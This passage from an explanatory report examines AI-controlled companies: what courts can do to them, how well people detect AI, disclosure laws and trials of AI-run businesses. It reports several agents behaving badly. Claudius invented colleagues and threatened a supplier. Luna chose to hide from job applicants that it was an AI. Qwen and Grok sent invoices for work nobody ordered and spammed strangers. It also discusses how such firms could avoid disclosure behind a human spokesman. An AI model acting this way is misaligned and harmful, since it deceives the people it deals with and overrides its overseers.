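The program might instead pose as a human on video. Something similar happened in New York on March 26, 2025, when Jerome Dewald appeared without a lawyer before a state appeals court in a dispute with a former employer. *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025) reports that Dewald had permission to play a recorded video but hadn't told the judges that the speaker would be artificial. The video showed a smiling young man in a sweater, who began, "May it please the court".

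Within seconds, Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was his lawyer. "I generated that," Dewald said. "That's not a real person." She told him she did not appreciate being misled and had the video switched off, then let him argue the case himself. He later apologized and said he had expected the avatar to speak without his usual mumbling. He also said he had first tried to make one that looked like him but had run out of time.

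The judge objected to the lack of warning. That same month, Arizona's Supreme Court began openly using two AI avatars to summarize its rulings for the public. The judge in Dewald's case may not have recognized the avatar as a fake. Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal and judge isn't amused* describes her as confused by the image. Her question about who the man was suggests that she may have taken him for a real lawyer, and she learned the truth because she asked and Dewald answered honestly.

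The case has little bearing on companies, because Dewald was allowed to argue for himself and Northfield isn't. Northfield's avatar would have to pose as a licensed lawyer, and a court can check whether a lawyer exists and has a license. Dewald's avatar was also presenting a legal argument, not giving evidence. A fake witness would have to give a name, take an oath and have a history that Dunmore's lawyer could look into.

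### What can a court do if Northfield loses?

Courts can use most of their powers against a company's property, whether or not a human controls the company. They have difficulty when they need someone to obey an order.

| Remedy | What would happen to Northfield | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | It would owe Dunmore money | It may not have enough |
| Seizure | Officers could take money from its bank account or sell its forklifts | They may be unable to reach bitcoin that only the program can spend |
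| Injunction | It would have to do something, or stop doing it | The program may not obey |
| Contempt | It could be fined, and so could people who knowingly helped it disobey | Nobody can put a program in jail |
| Receivership | A person chosen by the court would take over the business | That person needs the passwords |
| Dissolution | It would have to close and pay its debts | Copies of the program may run other companies |

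The Fabross case shows how much a court can do without punishing anyone personally. The US government brought a forfeiture action against a house in Houston that the company owned, naming the house itself as the defendant. When Fabross failed to comply with a court order, the judge struck out its claim to the house, and the government won.

An injunction is harder to enforce. Suppose the judge orders Northfield to keep Dunmore's furniture where it is until the trial, and the program tells the warehouse staff to move it anyway. The order also binds employees who know about it, so Price and his staff could be in contempt if they went along. That gives them a strong reason to refuse, and the program can't move the furniture without them. But if the judge ordered Northfield to hand over bitcoin that only the program could spend, jailing Price would achieve nothing. A court generally can't hold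 someone in civil contempt for failing to do something they can't do.

LoPucki sees this as a basic weakness. The government can threaten to imprison the human who controls a company, but not an algorithm. He argues that threats can't deter an algorithm from its goals, only from particular ways of achieving them. That exception matters a great deal for a business like Northfield. If its goal is profit and damages make breaking contracts unprofitable, a competent program will stop breaking them. Damages would be a much weaker deterrent for a program that pursued something other than money and would sacrifice the company to achieve it.

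Receivership may be the best remedy when a program does not comply with court orders, because it replaces the controller. The receiver would have the legal right to run Northfield, change its bank passwords and switch off the software.

LoPucki also worries about copying. If the same program controls companies in three places, courts could dissolve one and seize the second's assets without affecting the third. If a person ran all three, he says, a court could use that common control as a reason to ignore the legal boundaries between them. It is not obvious why common control by one program should matter less. Three separate copies that never communicate would be harder to treat as one business, but Dunmore might still be able to collect from a sister company if Northfield had moved its money there to avoid paying.

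### When the case depends on intent

A fraud claim, unlike Dunmore's contract claim, would require proof of intent. Suppose Dunmore accuses Northfield of promising the space for a year while planning to give it to whoever paid more. Dunmore would have to show that the promise was dishonest when Northfield made it, and courts usually look for dishonesty in the people who acted for the company. But Price may have believed the promise when he passed it on. The judge would then have to decide whether the program's plan counts as the company's intent, even though the program is legally a tool. The claim would also give Dunmore a good reason to ask who was making the decisions.

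Crimes raise the same problem, and the founder may also be hard to convict. LoPucki imagines a founder who tells a program to make as much money as possible, puts it in charge of a company and gives up control. If the program later has someone commit a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessly releasing the program. A court could still fine the company, and anyone who knowingly carried out the program's instructions could go to prison.

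Some countries put more responsibility on owners. LoPucki cites a German rule that applies to shareholders who let someone ineligible to be a director run the company, whether deliberately or through gross negligence. They must pay for the harm that person causes the company. The rule refers to a "person", so a court would first have to decide whether it covers software. It would be most useful against a founder who had kept the shares, since one who gave them up before the harm occurred could argue that the rule no longer applied.

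## Could customers, suppliers and job applicants tell that no human runs the company?

Customers, suppliers and job applicants would often notice that they were dealing with software, but few would conclude that software controls the company, because human-run firms use the same chatbots and voice systems. A customer also seldom has a reason to ask who makes the decisions, unlike a lawyer taking a deposition. People are least likely to notice software in text and more likely to notice it in live speech or video. The company has to send a human to meetings in person.

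### Text

The best evidence on text comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to find out whether a judge can tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In Jones and Bergen's version, the judge chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI model at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the human. The researchers ran 1,023 of these games with two groups, students and people recruited online.

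Judges in a Turing test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Random guessing would have produced 50 percent. But the model needed detailed instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. When the researchers told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test, judges picked it only 36 percent of the time.

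More time didn't help the judges much. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later experiment by the same researchers, with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, only 17 percent of the time, so they were evidently paying attention.

A customer who emails a company about a late delivery is in a worse position to detect a machine than these judges were. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine and could compare it with a real person. They also relied heavily on small talk, and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Business emails contain little small talk, and an AI writing them wouldn't need to sound like an introverted 20-year-old.

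A supplier may have better questions to ask. The students did slightly better than the online group, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they could draw on shared experiences and details of their campus. Similarly, a haulier who visits Northfield's warehouse every week could ask the company's purchasing department about the roadworks outside.

The instructions matter too. People wrote the persona in these experiments. Bergen told the university that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. In an AI-controlled company, the founder would have to write a persona before leaving, or the software would have to invent one. Current models may well be better at inventing one than GPT-4.5 was.

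Jones and Bergen left tests with expert judges and higher stakes for future work. Fifteen minutes is also still very short compared with a business relationship. A supplier might exchange hundreds of emails with the same named buyer over two years, and could compare his March emails with his November ones. Neither experiment tested whether software can keep up a persona for that long, or whether a supplier would care if it couldn't.

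### Voice

People are poor at recognizing recordings of AI voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners AI-generated copies of real people's voices. Listeners thought the copy and the original were the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

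In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-generated voices can seem more human than real ones, as other researchers had found when comparing AI-generated faces with photographs of real people. They found that cloned voices can sound realistic but did not find that they seem more human, so a cloned voice has no advantage over a real employee's.

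Listeners also mistake human voices for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of phone scams, researchers played people 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some with human speakers and some with AI voices. On average, the listeners did worse than chance, and they often judged the human voices to be AI. A caller may therefore wrongly suspect that a company's receptionist is a machine, even at a human-run firm.

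All these listeners heard recordings, and holding a conversation is harder than reading a script. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine AI voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They then asked 397 other people to listen and say whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the AI to be human 7 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

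The systems followed the conversation well and rarely contradicted themselves, but their delivery didn't sound human. The rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they seldom hesitated or said "um". Li and colleagues also made artificial dialogues by having speech software read prepared scripts. These passed as human more often than most of the live systems did, but less often than real people did. So software is more likely to pass when it can follow a script, for example to confirm that 40 pallets will arrive at nine, than when it has to negotiate the price.

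The results date from before mid-September 2025, and most of the systems were general assistants not designed to pass as human. Several often mentioned that they were AI, so the researchers told them not to and discarded the recordings in which they still did. A company could choose a more suitable system today. But listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8 percent of the time, against 64.2 percent for those who knew it least, so the public may improve with practice.

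Customers may also realize they are dealing with software when it fails at the job. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested AI voice systems on 278 customer service tasks. The systems completed 31 to 51 percent of them in a quiet setting, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise and varied accents. GPT-5 completed 85 percent by text. A customer who has to read out an order number three times may conclude that they are talking to software, although human call centers also make customers repeat themselves. An AI-controlled company could avoid the problem by steering customers towards email, as many human-run firms already do to save money.

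### Live video

Video calls used to be a reasonable check on whether someone was real, but they are becoming less reliable. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced a system that sees, hears and answers a caller at the same time. Tavus states on its product page, *Griffin*, that 48 percent of people who talked to the system on live video thought it was a real person. In *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) reports that 54 people each had a one-minute call without knowing what was on the other end, and 26 took the system for a human. In the same test, 2.4 percent took the previous system for a human.

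This is a large improvement, but Tavus sells the technology and tested it on only 54 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 61 percent. Even at 48 percent, about half the callers noticed within a minute. A company that held a weekly video call with its biggest supplier would need to do much better.

It also couldn't simply buy the system. Zhang reports that Tavus has released the system only to a few trusted testers because it is realistic enough to mislead people. Zhang also reports that Tavus is working on a feature that would force the system to disclose that it is AI.

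Prerecorded video makes deception easier because nobody can interrupt it. *SynthForensics* (2026) showed viewers pairs of videos, one real and one AI-generated, and asked which could be a fake. Viewers flagged the AI-generated one only about 40 percent of the time. An AI-controlled company could therefore put a convincing welcome message from a fictional chief executive on its website. This would be an unnecessary risk, since the company could instead film Owen Price, Northfield's human general manager, saying something true.

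### Meetings in person

An AI-controlled company automatically passes the basic test in person, because it has to send a human, so there is no artificial voice or face to detect. A supplier who visits the warehouse meets Price and looks at the forklifts.

The supplier might learn more by asking for something Price can't decide. If she asks for payment within 15 days instead of 60, he may say he needs to check and will email her tomorrow. A branch manager whose head office sets the terms would say the same, so this reveals little. If she asks to meet his boss, Price has to make an excuse. One refusal would not seem odd, since many company owners never meet suppliers, but it might after several years and a few large contracts.

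The question can come up sooner when a landlord or supplier asks for a personal guarantee, as they often do with small companies. This is the owner's promise to pay if the company can't. Northfield has no owner to sign one, and Price would be unwise to volunteer. The company could instead offer a larger deposit or pay in advance, as human-run firms do when an owner refuses to sign. It would get through the negotiation, but on worse terms than a comparable firm whose owner was willing to sign.

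Price could also eventually reveal that an AI runs the company, for example to a supplier who has lunch with him every month. The experiments on text, voice and video only test whether people can recognize a machine, so they don't cover this risk.

### Job interviews

Applicants will accept an interview with software even when they know that it is software. The strongest evidence is a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, at a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers assigned these at random:

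| Who conducted the interview | Applications | Share that led to a job offer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI voice system called Anna | 40,103 | 9.73 percent |
| A human recruiter | 13,557 | 8.70 percent |
| Whichever the applicant chose | 13,396 | Not part of this comparison |

The AI-led interviews led to 12 percent more job offers. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to still be in it after a month. The company's recruiters had expected the reverse, or at best no difference. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI-led interviews were no less productive.

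One likely reason is consistency. On average, the AI covered more of the required topics and got more of the information that recruiters use to make decisions. Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent chose the AI. These applicants tended to have lower test scores, so they may have chosen it to avoid a human recruiter.

About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7 percent. In a survey afterwards, applicants rated the AI interviews as less natural than human ones but were otherwise about as satisfied. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for human interviewers).

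Anna disclosed that it was an AI at the start of every call, so the experiment shows whether applicants accept an AI interviewer, not whether they can detect one. Anna also told applicants, truthfully, that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision. An AI-controlled company could not honestly promise that unless it let a manager like Price decide. A later section uses the case of an AI-run shop that hired its own staff to consider whether applicants would be as willing to accept a job from software.

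Call center jobs with high turnover may also be a favorable case. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that studies of highly automated interviews elsewhere have found differences in how much control applicants feel they have and how fair they think the process is. Applicants commonly ask who they would report to, and those applying for senior jobs usually expect to meet that person. Northfield can name Price as a warehouse worker's boss, but not as the boss of someone applying for Price's own job, so that applicant is the most likely to find out that no human runs the company.

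### Noticing AI is weak evidence about who is in control

Everyone who spoke to Anna knew they were talking to an AI, but they were all dealing with a human-run firm. As more human-run firms automate their customer service and recruitment, talking to an AI becomes weaker evidence of who runs the company.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this clue loses its value. Suppose a region has 1,010 storage firms, of which 10 are AI-controlled. All 10 answer customer emails with software, and customers always notice. What a customer should conclude depends on how many of the 1,000 human-run firms do the same:

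| Human-run firms that answer emails with software | All firms that do so | Chance that such a firm is AI-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 in 60, or about 17 percent |
| 900 | 910 | 10 in 910, or about 1.1 percent |

Before sending an email, the customer knows only that any given firm has a 10 in 1,010 chance of being AI-controlled, or about 1 percent. When few human-run firms use software, noticing it raises that chance to 17 percent. When most of them use it, noticing it barely changes the chance, because human-run firms now look like the AI-controlled ones, which behave the same way in both cases.

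A human voice on the phone could become slight evidence that an AI controls the company. Suppose only 100 of the human-run firms still have people answering the phone, while 4 of the 10 AI-controlled firms hire someone to answer so that they seem ordinary. Then 4 of the 104 firms where a person answers, or nearly 4 percent, are AI-controlled. These numbers are also invented, and the effect would disappear if AI-controlled firms were no more likely than human-run firms to have a person answering.

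A better clue would be something rare in human-run firms, such as being unable to name anyone who can overrule the general manager. But customers seldom ask about that, and a firm whose human owners hide behind nominees wouldn't name anyone either.

### Laws that require a company to disclose AI

Several laws now require businesses to tell people when they are talking to AI. The broadest is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people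 in the EU use their systems' output.

A provider is normally the firm that develops the system, but Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, points out that the duty also covers chatbots a company builds in-house. So Northfield would have to comply if it built its own chatbot for European customers. If it bought one, the seller would have to design the disclosure into it.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Kingsley Napley (2026) reports that many duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that selects job applicants, will not start until December 2, 2027. From then on, an employer using such software must have a person with real authority oversee it. This requirement comes closer to regulating control than Article 50 does, but Northfield could give that job to Price. He could then overrule the software's choice of warehouse worker, but not its decisions about the rest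 of the business.

US states have taken narrower approaches:

- **California:** A 2018 law prohibits using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply.
- **Utah:** Under a 2024 law, amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk situations.
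- **Maine:** A 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless they give clear notice.

Utah's and Maine's laws protect consumers, so a supplier that sells pallets to Northfield may have no right to be told that it is dealing with an AI. An employee of a European supplier is better protected, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who interacts directly with the AI.

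All of these laws apply to the conversation, not to the control of the company. Northfield could comply fully by putting "You are chatting with an AI assistant" at the top of every chat. Customers would have seen the same notice on the websites of many human-run firms. The notice would be true, but it might mislead them slightly, because people tend to assume that an assistant has a human boss.

If Price phones a customer and reads out what the program has written, the customer is talking to a human, and on a natural reading none of these laws would require Price to mention the program. An AI-controlled company can therefore avoid the disclosure by hiring someone to speak for it. A later section covers whether an AIC, the special type of company in Delaware's draft bill, would have to disclose more.

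If a customer asks who owns Northfield, the disclosure laws don't require it to answer, but a false answer could be fraud or a deceptive business practice. It would be safer to say "We don't give out that information," as plenty of private companies do.

### Does it matter who was speaking?

A customer with a complaint usually doesn't need to know whether a human or a program made the mistake, because the company is responsible either way. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example.

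Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers, and it replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after their ticket was issued. Moffatt relied on this, bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and applied for the discount within days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

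Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

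Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had given out false information without taking reasonable care. The tribunal did not name any careless employee; it was enough that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The ruling weakens an argument that a company like Northfield might make, that it could not have been careless because no human was involved.

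The decision comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. But it fits the American view, described earlier, that a program is a tool of whoever uses it. If Northfield's chatbot promised a customer three months of free storage, a US court would probably also ask what the company had said and whether the customer had reasonably relied on it.

Few customers would therefore need to find out who controls the company to win a claim. The exceptions are claims that depend on what someone intended, such as fraud, and cases where the company specifically promised that a human would do the work. If Northfield charged extra to have "an experienced manager personally review" each customer's insurance, and the program did the review, the customer would have a claim because no human was involved.

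## What happened when AI agents were given real businesses?

AI agents have learned to run a vending machine at a profit, but the shops, cafés and online businesses that people have given them since have lost money. The people who set up these businesses could overrule the software and sometimes did, so the businesses were AI-run but not AI-controlled. The trials therefore show what the software managed by itself and where a person had to step in, but they can't show whether an AI-controlled company would pass for a human-run one.

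### The office shop in Project Vend

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office messaging system. It could also search the web, keep notes and send emails.

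Claudius's emails could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, answered them while posing as a wholesaler. Its employees also restocked the shelves. The trial therefore tested how Claudius treated customers much more than how it would deal with real suppliers.

Claudius lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee questioned why it gave staff a 25 percent discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

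On March 31 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

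Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. After telling the staff this, it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

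The customers knew they were dealing with software, so nobody was fooled. The invented meetings would be a bigger problem for a company that had something to hide. A hired director or witness relies on what the company tells them, so a program that invents a colleague and a contract signing could send that person into a deposition with a false story, even if the program was not trying to deceive anyone.

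### Better tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's follow-up post, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

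One of the most useful changes Anthropic made was telling Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Adding a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive helped much less. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so an AI-controlled company might not gain much by having one copy of its software supervise another.

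People still had to approve purchases, because Anthropic gave Claudius no means of payment. An employee also stopped Claudius and Cash from agreeing to a fixed January price for a large amount of onions by telling them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

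Claudius made its most revealing mistake during a vote on the chief executive's name. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The organizers took back control and gave the job to Cash.

In an AI-controlled company, nobody would have the right to do that. Under the kind of operating agreement Bayern proposes, the program's announcement might itself count as the company's decision. A court could still refuse to enforce an appointment obtained by trickery, but someone would have to bring the case, and the new chief executive would be instructing the company's lawyer.

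Outsiders were harder on Claudius than Anthropic's staff were. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Did the vending machines become profitable?

The vending machines are the closest thing to an AI-run business with a steady profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's AI agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. By the end of that year, the best models could run a machine profitably, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a later post by the company. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the machine at Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better"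 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

Andon Labs is assessing its own work, and it is unclear whether the profit covers the cost of the model and the people who fill the machines. Still, Anthropic's sales figures improved greatly in less than a year.

Lichtenberg also describes a test with more mixed results. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, then tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that Claudius might well have accepted. But dozens of requests at once overwhelmed it. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

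### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs took on a harder business in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and the goal of making a profit. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying Luna could do "whatever it wanted" with the space.

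Luna chose the store's products, prices, opening hours and suppliers, according to *What happens when AI runs a store*, from the technology newsletter Sources. It also designed the branding and commissioned a mural. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the products it chose included the word game Bananagrams and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

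Accounts differ on how much of this people had to approve. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Andon Market published in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, in an article excerpted on Slashdot, wrote that humans must "rubber stamp" any decision. Andon Labs kept the final say either way, but Luna most likely handled the tinned seafood and greeting cards alone and referred larger spending to a person.

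### Did the applicants know?

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Moneywise reports that the interviews took place with the camera off, and that one of the workers, Felix Johnson, told reporters he had been wary because of AI scams.

Luna did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, reports that Luna chose not to disclose this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone. This is a real case of a business's AI agent deciding to hide what it was without being instructed to. It doesn't show that the concealment worked, because an applicant could have recognized the voice as artificial and kept talking.

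The concealment may also have been unnecessary, since few applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment refused to talk to an interviewer they knew was an AI. But that interviewer promised that a human would make the hiring decision, which Luna could not have promised as easily.

Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. Lichtenberg quotes its launch post as promising that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." The workers accepted an AI as their boss, but humans ran the company that owed them money. No one has tested whether people would take the same job from a company with no humans behind it.

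Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease. Petersson presented this as the one exception to Luna's autonomy, but it is a large one, because the landlord can pursue a human-run company for the rent. Andon Labs presumably holds the bank account behind Luna's credit card too.

The shop's website, by contrast, described Andon Market as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and identified Luna as "Owner". Software can't own a shop, so a customer who believed the website would have thought the business more independent of humans than it was. Publicity can also exaggerate an AI's control of a company, especially when being run by an AI attracts customers.

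### How well did Luna manage the shop?

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that within two weeks of opening, the store had problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September, when SFGate's reporter visited, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

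On a sunny weekday he found no other customers. The clerk was not allowed to sell him a can of Olipop soda, so he had to order it from Luna by phone. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

These losses are weak evidence that Luna was worse than a human manager. Rent and wages are high in San Francisco, and new gift shops with human managers often lose money too. There was also no second shop run by a human for comparison.

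One of the clerks told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he felt "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers. It also inspected photos of the floor, where it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. When it told him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored it to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off.

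In August, Luna initiated its first dismissal of a worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

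An AI manager that has to be reminded of its own rules may leave a bad employee in place for months. In that time, a dishonest director could do far more damage than a clerk who arrives late.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same spring. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how the company signed the lease and handed the business to an AI agent called Mona. The agent advertised for a barista, read the résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

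Mona was worse at running a kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

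Despite the headline about booming business, Google's model Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before one of OpenAI's GPT models took over, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. In September both the café and the San Francisco shop were still losing money, though technews reports that Andon Labs saw them improve with each better model. The change of model also shows that Andon Labs was in control, since it could replace the AI manager whenever it liked.

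The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor protection authorities, which is a good sign for the staff. But the result is weak evidence about whether an official could detect an AI-controlled company, because the café was openly an AI experiment and a human-run company was behind it.

### One AI agent, 24 hours and a $447 loss

Andon Labs' businesses had months to find customers. In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, whose AI agent had trouble with payment cards (described in an earlier section), gave OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol 24 hours. The agent, called Saul, received a working iPhone app with 61 users, $350 in cash and the instruction to "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

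Saul was good at the technical work and quickly found parts of the app to improve, but decided the app needed users more. It could not promote the app on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads. So it emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome and got permission to promote the app on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked it from posting there, it asked the founder to post for it. He agreed, which gave Saul an unpaid human representative within a day.

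Its other methods were worse. It repeatedly emailed people who had tested the app. It spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 testers that gave them an incentive to buy the product, which would have improved its numbers without any real demand. It changed the price six times in the final 12 hours and ended up giving the app away. It also lost three hours because it let its computer run out of memory. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

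The bank balance fell from $350 to $250.50, a loss of $99.50. The other $347.50 or so of the headline figure of $447 is probably the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs counted model use as part of the loss in its next trial. This would be the larger expense for a company that had to support itself.

### Seven models and $12,431 in invoices

In August, Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 each and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each agent also had a Mac mini, a checking account, an email address and its own Stripe account (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

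None of the agents earned anything from a customer. The only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. The seven balances fell from a combined $2,100 to $1,740.20, and the models cost around $2,800 to run. Several agents paused themselves for most of the time, and Meta's model Muse paused for more than 40 hours straight.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 did the most harm. It set up a service that checked public software projects for faults, sent free reports to the owners and tried to sell them a fuller version. When email providers limited its messages, it noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer. It then sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totalling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered and that it had not done. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

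Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used the same trick for $81. It also collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and offered to rewrite their résumés. One recipient complained publicly that the emails were arriving about three times a day.

The lab stopped the Qwen and Grok runs and voided the invoices once it learned what the agents were doing. In an AI-controlled company, nobody would have had the right to do this, but outsiders could still have acted. The email providers blocked Qwen without asking who controlled it, and a payment company or bank could close an account over similar complaints. An AI-controlled company could therefore fail because of its behavior, even if nobody discovers that an AI controls it.

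Three days is a short time to build a business from nothing, and an instruction to make as much money as possible encourages bad behavior. A founder who planned to give up control would presumably write more careful instructions. But she would have to get them right before leaving, whereas Bottleneck Labs could watch and intervene.

### Would newer models do better?

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these trials. Andon Labs tested some of them in a 77-hour trial that began on November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each came up with and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, debit cards and Stripe payments. It banned unsolicited sales messages, so the agents could not repeat the worst of what Qwen and Grok had done.

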